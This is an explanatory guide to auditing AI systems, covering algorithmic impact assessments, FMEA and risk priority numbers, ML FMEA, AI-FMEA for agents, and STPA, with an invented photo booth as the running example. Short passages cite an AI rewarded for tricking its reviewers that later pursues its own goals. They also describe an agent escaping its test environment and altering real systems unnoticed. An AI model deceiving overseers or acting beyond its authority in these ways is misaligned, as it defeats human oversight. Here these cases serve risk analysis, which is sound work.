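Microsoft's template suits the combined audit best, because teams have to describe predictable failures, including false positives and false negatives, and how they affect each group. A use counts as sensitive if it could affect a person's legal position or life opportunities, cause injury, or threaten human rights. A photo booth team would probably answer "no" to all three. It should still identify the excluded customers when it completes the fairness section, which covers differences in quality of service between demographic groups. The template has no field for severity, so the auditors would have to add one.

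Canada's questionnaire produces a score from 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the 77 mitigation points may deduct 15 percent from its risk score. A hypothetical project with 90 risk points, or 53 percent of the maximum, would be at Level III, "high impact". It would stay there with 61 mitigation points, but a 62nd would qualify it for the deduction and lower its score to 76.5 points, or 45 percent. That would move it to Level II, "moderate impact", although the same people would face the same decision.

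The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. A department that has not investigated a harm can therefore get a lower score on questions about risk than one that has. An internal auditor who borrows the questionnaire should reverse that rule, or at least list the unknown answers separately.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, but no organisation has to carry one out yet. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus has moved the obligations for the relevant high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The amendment kept the assessments but allows organisations to refer to their data protection assessments in them. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, warns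 that this could become a shortcut that reduces fundamental rights to data protection. For example, a photo booth assessment done that way might cover stored images thoroughly but leave out the guests who get no picture.

The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system. If the screening tool counted as high-risk, a European child welfare agency would have to do the assessment, rather than the consultancy that built it. But the agency could draw on the developer's assessment, which gives developers a practical reason to write a good one.

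### What real assessments changed

Companies seldom publish their assessments, but a summary of one shows what an assessment can change before launch. Google planned to sell a service that identifies celebrities in film and television footage, and commissioned BSR, a non-profit consultancy, to assess it. BSR's summary, *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019), identifies the celebrities themselves as a vulnerable group, which few engineers would have considered them to be. They can face harassment on a scale that most private people do not, and some may have consented to the use of their image without understanding what they were agreeing to. Because "celebrity" has no agreed definition, the database could also include children.

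BSR recommended a narrow definition of celebrity, and Google said it would include only people whose main profession involves voluntarily attracting media attention. Google also planned to let celebrities opt out, sell only to approved customers in media, entertainment and sports, and restrict those customers to professionally filmed material. At launch, Google Cloud said it had limited the service to a predefined list of celebrities and that BSR's input had been essential in shaping the product.

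The evidence comes from Google and BSR themselves, however. Google paid for the assessment, although BSR kept editorial control, and nobody can tell which safeguards Google would have adopted anyway. BSR also recommended regular reviews with customers to find misuse, because Google has limited insight into how they use the service. The summary mentions no commitment from Google to hold these reviews. BSR did not examine performance data, which Google reviewed separately. BSR warned that such a product might recognise people of some races more accurately than others, and in a combined audit the testers would receive that warning directly.

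A low risk score can limit the scrutiny a system receives. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* reports a score of 30, or Level I, for a machine-learning tool that helps manage employment insurance work. At that level, the department needs no peer review and does not have to notify the people concerned. That may well be proportionate for the tool, but it means that no outside expert has to check the answers that produced the low score.

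The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, designed a process in which an outsider checks the assessment. Its *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) proposed the process for a planned National Health Service database of medical images. Companies and researchers who wanted the images would first complete an assessment. Its *Algorithmic impact assessment user guide* (2022) sets out an exercise for applicants to reflect on possible impacts and a participatory workshop, followed by a decision on data access and publication of the assessment. Developers would have a strong reason to take the workshop seriously, because the health service could refuse them the images. The process was designed for a database that was still being planned, so the proposal provides no evidence that it changed a system.

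### Who decides what counts as an impact

Metcalf and colleagues raise the more basic objection that assessors partly create impacts by choosing which harms to measure and how. In environmental assessments, for example, an impact is a change in water quality, while the harm is the illness of someone who drinks the water. The measured impact can be a poor proxy for the harm.

Their clearest example is another BSR assessment, which examined Facebook's role in Myanmar in 2018. About 650,000 Rohingya refugees had fled the country, and critics accused the platform of playing a key role in the conflict. The assessors followed the standard list of human rights and, under the right to security, recorded that Facebook might fail to identify and remove accounts that spread hate speech or incited violence. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the report never mentioned the refugee crisis. Despite this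 flaw, the assessment had some effect, as Facebook removed accounts linked to the military under pressure from both the assessment and the public.

The Allegheny tool had the same problem within the model. It predicted whether someone would report a child again and whether the authorities would place the child in foster care, which are other people's actions rather than abuse itself. If the authorities have been quicker to remove children from poor families, a tool that predicts removals accurately will repeat that pattern, so accuracy could not settle the ethical question in the county's review.

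A company finds harms through an assessment, but it can judge whether the assessment was complete only by knowing which harms exist, which requires another assessment. Metcalf and colleagues call this problem the "assessor's regress". It is worse when the company judges its own work, since it can gradually settle on a definition of "impact" that its products satisfy.

Impact assessments can be useful despite this objection. *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* accepts that fear of liability and the profit motive will make it hard to get companies to consider social impacts early, but argues that the assessment documents can help policymakers learn even when companies only partly comply. Even Metcalf and colleagues prefer self-study to no study. They propose that developers, regulators, independent experts and affected communities agree on which harms to measure, and that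 someone in the process have the power to demand changes.

### Whether affected people take part

In practice, organisations often consult other people in place of those affected. Allegheny County reported six community meetings about its screening tool. Pandey and Saxena found that the "community" consisted of agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. They examined 22 documents on AI systems in three American localities, eight of them about Allegheny, and found none in which the families whose records the tool uses appeared as participants. In separate research, affected families had objected that the tool treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting. The official documents contain no evidence that the county considered this objection.

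Pandey and Saxena cite a survey of more than 80 papers, which found that in most of the projects, affected people were consulted or represented by others but had no share in the decision. The three cases are consistent with this finding. However, they were chosen for their differences, so they can't show how common the pattern is, and documents alone can't rule out that a parent spoke at a meeting.

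Oakland, California, has gone further by requiring its city council to consider a Privacy Advisory Commission's recommendation, and to find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs, before it approves surveillance technology. But the commission consisted of nine volunteers without full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the police and the City Attorney's Office had withheld documents the commission had requested. A company's ethics board would usually have less power, since no law obliges the company to consider its recommendations.

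Scoring systems can also make consultation optional. In Canada's questionnaire, consultation is worth 10 of the 77 mitigation points. A department that consulted nobody could still earn the other 67 points, or 87 percent of the total, which is enough to qualify for the full deduction from its risk score.

There is little evidence on whether participation uncovers harms that experts would miss. *Queering the Audits (2026)* describes a workshop in which 16 people, all with technical backgrounds in AI, had 30 minutes to analyse AI systems for harms to queer communities. The organisers present the workshop as a proof of concept and did not compare its results with those of an ordinary audit of the same systems. Still, an autistic customer would probably spot the photo booth's main fault faster than an engineer who always smiles in photos. A company could test this cheaply by asking two groups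 to examine the same product and comparing the harms they find.

An internal auditor can make outsiders harder to ignore, but cannot give them the power that Oakland's commission has. The assessment should record every objection in the objector's own words, including the objection that the system should not exist. Beside each one, it should record the company's answer and the name of the person who gave it.

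### Signs of a weak assessment

A completed form can look thorough but be too vague for testers to use. In 2024 Callaghan Innovation, a New Zealand government agency, used Microsoft's template to assess GovGPT, a pilot chatbot that answers questions about public services. The agency later released the completed form, Whitman, Atkinson and Garland's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT*, under the country's freedom of information law. Its final summary lists one potential harm, "Outputs containing biased information", but doesn't specify who would receive the biased information or how it might affect them.

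Other answers contradict each other. Early in the form, the team acknowledges that the chatbot works less well in languages with fewer speakers or less data. But in the fairness section, it states that people who do not speak English will get the same quality of service where possible, and the list of supported languages is still the placeholder "[INSERT]". The team also answered "no" to every trigger for sensitive uses, although one of the chatbot's suggested questions is about which benefits a business owner can receive, and a wrong answer could cost someone money they were entitled to.

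The released copy may be a draft, since the sign-off is blank. Officials also withheld the table of harms to each group, which may have been more specific. But if Whitman and colleagues identified particular harms in that table, they left them out of the summary, where the template calls for all of them.

A useful entry names a group, describes what happens to its members and gives a reason for the severity rating. The following examples show the difference for the two client projects.

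| Weak entry | Entry a tester can use | Severity and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Some users may experience bias | Guests who keep a neutral expression get no picture | High at a one-off event without a manual button; low with one |
| There are privacy risks | The booth stores images of guests who gave up, including children | High, because people cannot replace their faces if the images leak |
| Families may be affected | A safe family goes through an investigation and may lose custody of a child | Very high if it ends in separation, which later contact may not repair |

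A tester can learn from the first usable entry whom to recruit and what to count. The weak entry beside it would be true of almost any AI product.

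## Listing and ranking the ways the system can fail

After the social impact assessment has identified whom the system could harm, the auditors use a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to work out what would have to go wrong. They record it in a table where each row describes one failure, from the function that breaks down to the person harmed.

*An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which analysts start by breaking the system into functions and end by acting on the risks they have found.

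### Functions and failure modes

Analysts begin by writing down what each part of the system, or each step of a process, should do. The wording affects which events count as failures. If the photo booth team writes "take a picture when the guest smiles", a booth that ignores a guest with a neutral expression is doing what it should, and the table of failures will omit the event. The event would count as a failure if the team wrote "take a picture when the guest wants one". An auditor who has just finished the impact assessment should insist on the second wording.

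The analysts then ask how each function could go wrong. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) sorts the possible failures of an image generator into four types, which also fit the booth.

| Type of failure | What happens to the function | Photo booth example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | It stops completely | The camera never fires |
| Partial | It works only some of the time or for some people | The booth ignores some customers' smiles |
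| Excessive | It goes further than it should | The booth fires without a smile |
| Unintended | The system does something nobody asked for | The booth keeps or reuses face images without consent |

*Severity, Occurrence, and Detection Criteria for Design FMEA*, a reference guide for car engineers, also lists intermittent failures. A detector that works in daylight but not under coloured party lights would fail intermittently.

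Going through the types in order makes the team consider failures beyond the most obvious one, which is usually complete loss. Staff would notice a dead camera within minutes, but they could run a booth for years without noticing that it ignores some guests, because most people get their pictures.

### Effects, causes and controls

A failure can look harmless where it occurs but have serious effects higher up in the system, so analysts trace its effects upwards. When the booth misses a smiling guest, the detector returns "no smile", which is an ordinary output. One level up, the camera does not fire. At the level of the party, the guest is missing from the album.

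A failure can also have several causes. A full FMEA gives each cause its own line, since one may be far more common than another, but the table below combines them to keep the example short.

The last things to record before scoring are the controls, meaning whatever the company already does to prevent a failure or catch it before it affects a customer. All the entries here are invented.

| Failure mode | Effect | Possible causes | Existing control |
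|---|---|---|---|
| Booth ignores some customers' smiles | Guest leaves without a picture | Unrepresentative training photographs; high threshold; no manual button | Team checks the overall success rate |
| Booth keeps or reuses face images without consent | Guest loses control of their face data | Technician leaves a diagnostic mode on, and the booth saves every image | None |
| Booth fires without a smile | Wasted print | Detector mistakes talking for smiling | Staff look through the day's prints |

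The first row covers every guest who does not smile the way the detector expects, including those who smile with their mouths closed and those who keep a straight face. Its control is weak because the overall success rate in the invented trial did not show that this group was excluded.

### Scoring the photo booth

Analysts score each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, occurrence and detection, then multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number (RPN). The scores mean little until the team has written down what each number stands for.

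The car guide gives severity scores of 9 and 10 to failures that affect safety or break government regulations, an 8 to a vehicle that does not work at all, and a 6 to one that drives but has lost a comfort feature. An AI auditor should not copy this scale unchanged, because its lower scores depend on how many customers notice a defect, with a 4 if more than 75 percent do and a 2 if fewer than 25 percent do. That is sensible for a dashboard rattle, but in the photo booth it would make a failure count as less severe because it affects only a minority, even though the occurrence score already reflects how many people are involved.

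The car guide's occurrence scale is a poor fit too. It gives a 10 to any failure that occurs in at least 100 of 1,000 vehicles, and an 8 to one that occurs in 20 of 1,000. A detector that misses 3 percent of guests would score 8 or 9, leaving almost no room to distinguish it from a much worse one. The booth's auditors therefore write their own scale based on sessions, where a session is one guest's attempt to get a picture. The part they need most is below, again with invented numbers.

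| Occurrence score | Share of sessions in which the failure happens |
|---|---|
| 5 | Above 2 percent and up to 5 percent |
| 6 | Around 5 percent, when the estimate is too rough to choose between 5 and 7 |
| 7 | Above 5 percent and up to 10 percent |
| 8 | Above 10 percent and up to 20 percent |

With this scale, the team arrives at its initial scores, which are invented as well.

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
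|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booth ignores some customers' smiles | 6 | 5 | 7 | 210 |
| Booth keeps or reuses face images without consent | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |
| Booth fires without a smile | 4 | 6 | 3 | 72 |

Each number needs a written reason beside it. The severity of 6 is a compromise between a wedding, where the guest has no second chance, and a shopping centre, where a customer can return another day. A team that rented its booths only to weddings should rate the severity higher. The 9 for stored images is based on the high rating in the impact assessment and the possible breach of privacy law.

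For occurrence, the team estimates that the camera will fail to respond to about 3 percent of guests and fire by mistake for roughly 5 percent, and that technicians rarely leave the diagnostic mode on. The auditors will revise these estimates after testing.

The detection scores depend on the evidence each failure leaves. A mistaken firing is easy to detect because it produces a print that anyone can look at. When a guest gives up, there is no print, so the failure is hard to find in the booth's records. Stored images are even harder to detect, because someone would have to inspect the disk to find them, and even a thorough test of the smile detector would not reveal them.

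### Which way the detection scale runs

A high detection score means that a failure is hard to catch, and teams can easily get this backwards. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), by Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, describes a scale on which 1 is the least likely to be detected and 10 the most likely. Their 2023 paper reverses the scale. Both papers treat a higher risk priority number (RPN) as a higher risk, which makes sense only with the 2023 scale.

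The 2022 wording is probably a slip. The 2023 paper uses the car industry's scales, and in the car guide a detection score of 10 means that no control can detect the failure. Wheeler's *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (2011) also defines the score as the difficulty of detecting a problem in advance.

For the booth, reversing the scale would turn the detection scores of 7, 8 and 3 into 4, 3 and 8. The RPNs would then be:

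- 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 for ignored smiles
- 9 × 2 × 3 = 54 for stored images
- 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 for mistaken firings

The wasted prints would move from last place to first, and the stored images would drop to the bottom because they are so hard to find.

The name "detection" can lead people to score it backwards. Reliamag's *How to Perform FMEA*, a trade guide, introduces the score with the question "how likely will we catch it before customer impact?" Someone who answers "very likely" and writes down a 9 has reversed the scale, because a high score means the failure is hard to catch.

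Ratings in words carry the same danger. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe an AI system that is rewarded in training for tricking human reviewers and later takes harmful actions in pursuit of its own goals. They rate the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as low and the detection as "Extremely Low". In numbers, that detection rating has to be 10. If severity is 10 and occurrence is 2, the RPN is 200, but an analyst who wrote 1 for detection because the word was "low" would get 20. A team can avoid most of this confusion by heading the column "difficulty of detection".

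### What is wrong with the RPN

Even when the scale runs in the right direction, the risk priority number (RPN) is questionable. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) describes the method as well documented and easy to apply, but "seriously flawed from a technical perspective".

The basic fault of the RPN is that it multiplies ranks. As an article in Quality Digest explains, multiplication assumes that the distances between numbers mean something, which is not true of ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. The car guide's occurrence scale shows how large the distortion can be. A score of 5 stands for 2 failures per 1,000 vehicles and a score of 10 for at least 100 per 1,000. Going from 5 to 10 therefore multiplies the failure rate by at least 50 but only doubles the RPN.

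Multiplying the scores also lets low ones offset a high one. A failure with the worst possible severity can score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 and rank below a middling one that scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. In the car guide's specimen form, a failure that could lead to injury starts at 10 × 5 × 2 = 100. After the team acts, its occurrence score falls to 2 and its RPN to 40, but its severity is still 10.

The three scores have 1,000 possible combinations but give only 120 different RPNs. No combination gives a number between 900 and 1,000, while other values recur many times. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* lists these duplicates among the method's faults. The booth's 72 for mistaken firings, for instance, can come from 24 combinations. A manager who saw only the 72 could not tell whether the failure was a constant nuisance that harms nobody (1 × 9 × 8) or a grave failure that almost never happens (9 ×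 1 × 8).

Small disagreements can also change the order. If one member of the booth's team thought technicians left the diagnostic mode on slightly more often, and raised the occurrence score for stored images from 2 to 3, the RPN would rise from 144 to 216, above the 210 for ignored smiles. Raising the severity score for stored images from 9 to 10 would add only 16 to the RPN.

RPNs from different products are even less comparable. In the numbers above, an AI system that learns to trick its reviewers scores 200, which is lower than the score for a photo booth that fails to respond to smiles. The booth's severity scale was written for parties, so a 6 on it is hardly comparable to a 10 for an AI system that could cause economic or physical damage. RPNs can at best put the failures of a single system in a rough order, so a company can't use them to decide which of its systems most needs attention.

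### Acting on severity first

The car guide avoids the worst of these faults by using the RPN last. Engineers first address failures of critical severity, then those with a significant combination of severity and occurrence, and finally the top 20 percent of the rest by RPN. The guide sets no RPN threshold above which the team must act or below which it need not.

Under this rule, the booth's team would start with the stored images, whose severity is 9, even though ignored smiles have the higher RPN. That seems right, because a leak could harm a guest for years. A different engineer could add a manual button in the meantime, so the excluded guests should not have to wait until the privacy work is finished.

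The guide also ranks the possible repairs. Eliminating the failure is best, followed by making it rarer, and improving detection is the last option. The RPN does not reflect this order. Suppose the team installed an alarm that reported stored images, which reduced the failure's detection score from 8 to 2. The RPN would fall from 144 to 36, below that of the wasted prints, but the booth would still be saving the images. Removing the diagnostic mode instead would stop the booth from saving them.

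According to the guide, severity usually stays the same after a repair unless the team eliminates the failure. The manual button is an exception because it makes a missed smile less serious without improving the detector.

In 2019, American and German car industry bodies published a joint FMEA handbook that replaced the RPN with an action priority, as Reliamag explains. Analysts still give the three scores, but they look up the combination in a table that lists its priority as high, medium or low. The tables give most weight to severity and least to detection. This removes the multiplication and makes the value judgement visible, since anyone can see which combinations the industry considers urgent. But the tables were made for cars, so an AI auditor would need to check whether the industry's judgements suit harms such as exclusion or the loss of a child.

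*A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* (Franceschini and Galetto, 2001) goes further and ranks failures directly from the team's qualitative ratings, without converting them to numbers. A list as short as the booth's may not need even this method, because three people can discuss three failures in an afternoon. Formal ranking becomes useful when the list has hundreds of rows.

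All these remedies rely on the severity rating being right, and rules that put severity first rely on it more than the RPN does. If the impact assessment understated how much exclusion matters to autistic guests, a better formula would not move the failures that exclude them up the list.

Whichever rule the team chooses, each action needs an owner and a date. The team should also not wait for a complete table to act. SAE International's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, a technical standard, requires analysts to tell the people responsible about significant risks quickly, and describes the purpose of the analysis as improved designs, "not forms or databases that are filled out". For example, an auditor who finds that the booth is saving images of children's faces should call the developers that day.

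### FMEA-AI and fairness between groups

The booth's occurrence score of 5 is an average over all guests. In the invented trial, the camera failed for 40 percent of the guests who did not smile the way the detector expects. That rate is well above the band for a score of 8, so the occurrence score for this group would be 9 or 10 and the RPN would be at least 6 × 9 × 7 = 378. An ordinary FMEA form has no column for the people a failure affects, so a team using one could miss this group's higher RPN.

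Li and Chignell (2022), in *FMEA-AI*, propose extending FMEA to name the user groups and consider fairness when estimating likelihood and severity. They were responding to impact assessments, such as Canada's questionnaire, that give a regulator one risk level for an entire system. A company also needs to know which components fail and which people each failure affects. Li and Chignell chose FMEA partly because engineers already know it and might resist an unfamiliar method.

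They define fairness as the proportional satisfaction of claims. People with equally strong claims to something should receive it to the same degree, and people with stronger claims should receive more. In the booth, every guest has the same claim to a picture. The camera satisfied that claim for 60 percent of one group and more than 99 percent of everyone else, so it was unfair by this definition.

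Applying the definition, which Li and Chignell call objective, requires a judgement about how strong each claim is. That judgement is easy for party guests but harder for the child abuse screening tool, where a child in danger has a claim to protection and a safe family has a claim to be left alone. The definition does not determine how these two claims compare, so the team would again have to choose a ratio of harms.

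The method also needs a probability for each failure mode. A note in *FMEA-AI* suggests that tests or formal verification could establish likelihoods with high certainty, but this is optimistic for small groups. With 24 failures among 60 guests, the 95 percent margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 52 percent. Even 28 percent would be far too high for the booth, but a margin that wide could easily hide a smaller difference between groups.

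### The ML FMEA and training pipelines

Many of the booth's failures begin long before a guest uses it. In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) look for such failures in the work of building the model. Most of the group work at Torc, which develops self-driving vehicles, and they borrowed the idea from car factories, where each row of a process FMEA analyses a step on the production line instead of a part of the car. They treat machine learning as a production line and the model as its product.

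They divide the work into 11 steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after launch, and provide a template that already lists failures, causes and known precautions for each step. Guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" help a team think of more failures. Several of the listed failures would apply to the booth, as in these invented examples.

| Pipeline step | Failure in the template | What it could mean for the booth |
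|---|---|---|
| Collect data requests | The request is incomplete | The team asks for labelled smiles but not for people who keep a straight face |
| Analyse the model | The team relies on a single metric | An overall success rate of 97 percent hides the excluded group |
| Validate the model | The test set is unrepresentative | The testers are colleagues who all grin for photographs |
| Analyse feedback | Nobody collects feedback | The company never hears from guests who gave up |

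Looking at each step can keep a team from fixing the wrong thing. In Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, an online presentation later in 2025, a speaker pointed out that teams often respond to a failure by trying to improve the training data. The data may be fine and the labels wrong. If the people who labelled the booth's training photographs had marked closed-mouth smiles as "not smiling", adding thousands of pictures labelled the same way would not help.

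The speakers also explained that the severity score for each step comes from an analysis of the whole system, because a mistake in data collection is only as serious as the harm it leads to. Occurrence scores for the whole system are based on those for the individual steps. This suits a combined audit because the auditors have already judged the severity of each harm in the impact assessment.

Some of the precautions in the paper do not address the failures listed beside them. For an incorrect choice of algorithm, Schmitt and colleagues recommend automatically tuning its settings, which would still leave the team with the wrong algorithm. At the event, Schmitt gave better advice, which was to train two or three kinds of model and compare them. For badly scaled data, the paper recommends automatically creating new features, which may not correct the scaling. The paper suggests using the template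 as a checklist, among other uses, but a team that did so could tick off both precautions without fixing either fault.

The 2025 paper did not apply the method to a real model. At the event, Schmitt called it conceptual and said that Torc had been trying it on a model for several months. Another speaker warned that using the method without a separate hazard and risk analysis "would be problematic".

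*The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) reports applications to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots and several changes to the method. A new "Step Zero" covers the problem definition and the hazards of the whole system. A new "Step 5" covers ground truth, meaning the labels or other answers that a model learns from, and the reward signals that developers use to train some models. The paper also gives new criteria for severity, occurrence and detection, because the traditional ones proved ambiguous for machine learning.

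These changes address gaps in the original pipeline, which started with a request for data, after someone had already decided what the model was for. At Step Zero, the booth's team could still ask whether a smile is a sensible trigger, and at Step 5 it could catch the closed-mouth smiles with the wrong label. Schmitt and colleagues now call the method "proven", but their abstract describes its benefits without giving any count of failures found or accidents prevented. The applications are better evidence that the first version was incomplete than that the new one makes systems safer.

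### AI-FMEA and agents

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps and can use tools such as a search engine or a database. It can fail even when each of its parts appears to work, which is one reason critics doubt that FMEA suits AI. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician accepts it and makes an incorrect repair.

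To include such cases, their AI-FMEA looks for failures at four levels:

- technical components, such as a model that makes a wrong prediction
- the agent's working loop, in which it may choose the wrong tool or fail to stop
- the agent's conduct, including any action it had no authority to take
- the network of agents and the people who govern it

A single incident can involve all four levels. In a cybersecurity test, an agent might find a way out of its test environment, continue past the boundary and alter real systems, while the people running the test fail to notice. An analyst who stopped at the first level would recommend closing the way out and might never ask why the people running the test missed what happened.

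Pan and colleagues list 12 failure modes with their typical causes, warning signs and controls. The list covers more than wrong answers.

| Failure mode | Typical causes | Warning signs | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | Unclear instructions; too many permissions | Attempts to run destructive commands | Minimal permissions; human confirmation; a way to undo the action |
| Poisoned or outdated memory | The agent never discards old entries or resolves conflicts | The same unsupported claim keeps returning | Filters on what enters memory; expiry of old entries |
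| Information loss between agents | Each agent passes on a summary | Critical facts disappear along the way | Source excerpts; fewer handovers |

The list has no severity, occurrence or detection scores. Elsewhere in the paper, Pan and colleagues offer a simple measure of an agent's safety risk:

risk ≈ probability of a violation × average severity of a violation

This avoids the RPN's basic fault if a team can measure severity in real units, such as money lost. But Pan and colleagues point out that most of an agent's failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. A team that ran a hundred tests might see no catastrophic failures and calculate a misleadingly low average.

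They also cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If a company uses a second copy of a model to check the first, the copy may well miss the same mistakes, so the team should score the failure as harder to detect than if the check were independent.

AI-FMEA remains untested. The paper's three case studies illustrate other reliability methods, using data from self-driving cars, a laboratory test of a classifier and a simulation of perception errors.

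In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) tried an FMEA-style ranking on a working agent, but they ranked the warnings it generated instead of a list of possible failures. The agent, an early version with known defects, checked documents for a financial audit. They ran it 220 times on made-up documents, some with planted errors. Instead of detection, they assessed exposure, meaning how much of the system a failure affects and for how long.

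Fixed rules sent 243 critical findings to human reviewers and left 10,210 less severe ones to automatic tracking, so people had to read about one finding in 43. The monitoring also found a defect in how the agent's stages fitted together in every run. However, it could not distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones, so reviewers could have read all 243 findings without learning which documents contained the errors.

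## Choosing between failure mode analysis and system-level hazard analysis

Each row of an FMEA starts with something going wrong. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that this makes the method unsuitable for AI. She criticises the SMACTR paper, among others, for borrowing a hardware technique without saying how it differs from techniques for whole systems. The security company Trail of Bits published her paper in March 2023, and it has been on a preprint server since June 2026. Her argument runs as follows:

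- Engineers developed FMEA for hardware parts, which fail at random and at rates that engineers can measure.
- Software and AI systems fail because of their design, so the failure rates of parts reveal little about the cause.
- A system can cause harm while every part does what its specification requires.
- An FMEA covers only the parts, so it misses these harms.

Khlaaf would still use FMEA on hardware components within a wider assessment. If she is right about AI, the combined audit has a serious weakness, because the adversarial testers choose their targets from the FMEA's list of failures.

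### Random faults and design faults

Khlaaf is right that FMEA began with hardware. Bearings eventually wear out, and a manufacturer that has observed thousands of them knows roughly how often they fail.

Software behaves differently, but its failures can still have a rate. If a tester shows the photo booth's detector the same photograph of a closed-mouth smile a hundred times, the detector will probably miss the smile every time. At a party it fails only sometimes, because only some guests smile that way. A team can estimate how many guests do, but the estimate holds for that kind of crowd and may be badly wrong for another.

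Khlaaf's framework also needs likelihood estimates. In one example, she rates the likelihood of a language model producing biased text as "occasional", between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, but she leaves the method for determining likelihoods outside the scope of her paper. The difficulty of estimating likelihoods affects any method that uses them to rank AI risks.

She is also right that software failures come from design. A technician can fix a broken camera in the booth by replacing it with an identical one, but an identical copy of the smile detector would still leave the same guests without pictures. Machine learning makes the fault harder to find because developers design how a model learns, not what it learns, so reading the design won't reveal it.

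An analyst can still record a design fault in an FMEA. The form has a column for causes, and two of the causes in the booth's table, a high threshold and a missing manual button, are design decisions. Khlaaf's objection applies fully only to an analyst who gives each component a failure rate and does no further analysis.

### Harm when every part works

A system can cause harm without a broken part, as one aircraft accident shows. Thrust reversers help a plane stop on the ground but must not deploy in the air, so the software on the Airbus A320 blocked them until it detected a landing. According to *A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017), the software checked for 6.3 tons of weight on each main landing gear strut and a wheel speed of at least 72 knots. In one unusual landing, it kept the reversers locked and prevented the pilots from overriding it. The reversers did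 not deploy until nine seconds after touchdown, and the plane ran off the runway, crashed and caught fire.

An FMEA could have a row for this, listed as an excessive function, because the software is meant to block the reversers in flight but also blocks them on the ground. The analyst would still have to imagine a landing that the software does not recognise. The photo booth is easier, because an analyst who defines its function by what guests want will list the exclusion of some guests as a failure.

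An FMEA can also cover more than parts, so Khlaaf's conclusion is too strong. Touzet and colleagues describe FMEA as a study of failure modes "within a process", although in the same table they say it focuses on individual components or functions. The ML FMEA covers each step in building a model, including steps that people carry out.

The objection still holds for harms that build up from several acceptable steps, such as the separate decisions by the booth's data engineer, developer and designer. An FMEA analyst asks how each step could fail, one at a time, so such a harm has no obvious row in the table. SMACTR relies on interviews to reveal these combinations, but an interviewer may not know which combinations to ask about.

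### How STPA works

Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer whose argument supports those interviews, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find such combinations. STPA treats safety as a matter of control. A controller is any person, team or program that gives commands to something else and receives feedback from it. Analysts look for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, then ask why a controller might give them. They need no special equipment, and a Google presentation at SREcon (2025) calls STPA a "paper and pencil method".

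The following invented example applies its four steps to a company that rents out photo booths and can change their smile threshold remotely.

**Losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome that someone with a stake in the system considers unacceptable, such as a guest leaving a party without a picture. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to a loss. Here, the hazard is a booth with a threshold that some guests cannot reach and no other way to take a picture. The booth can stay in that condition for weeks before such a guest arrives, which gives the company time to notice it.

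**Control structure.** The analysts diagram who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback comes back. The product team sets the detector's threshold, and the detector triggers the camera. The booth logs how many pictures it took, and venue staff report wasted prints, but nothing records the guests who give up.

**Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analysts consider four ways it could be unsafe. The table lists them for the command "change the smile threshold".

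| How the command could be unsafe | Photo booth example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The team leaves the threshold high after a customer complains about missing pictures |
| The controller gives it when it causes a hazard | The team raises the threshold to save prints, and the booth ignores more guests |
| The controller gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The team sends out a new threshold before testing it |
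| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | A threshold meant for one noisy party stays in place for the next month's bookings |

The analysts then write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about. Suppose venue staff complain about wasted prints, so the team raises the threshold. The complaints stop and the team concludes that the change worked, but it never hears from the guests the booth now ignores. The team made a reasonable decision on the information it had, and the detector applied the new setting correctly.

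The scenario also suggests adding a counter for abandoned sessions to the booth, because the team should not raise the threshold without knowing how many guests give up. Engineers who worked only on the detector's accuracy would be unlikely to think of adding one.

Engineers at Google describe a real outage with a similar pattern. The company sets quotas for the computing resources its internal services can use, and a program reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less. In 2021, the program received a usage figure that was far too low for a critical service. It acted as designed and calculated a quota well below what the service was using. Google had built in a delay of several weeks to let someone intervene, but nobody received notice of the pending change. When the program applied the new quota, the service failed.

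An FMEA of the measurement software might have caught the wrong figure, which was an ordinary failure. The missing notice would have been harder to find because the design had no step for sending one.

Google first used STPA in 2020. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that two engineers working part-time for five months on a pilot study found defects behind at least four major incidents, which the company would probably have avoided had it done the analysis earlier. Google's engineers have since reported hundreds of scenarios from other systems, and each analysis took some engineer-weeks. These results suggest that STPA is useful in a large software company, but they come from its users, who do not report what an FMEA of the same systems would have found.

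### The text-to-image study

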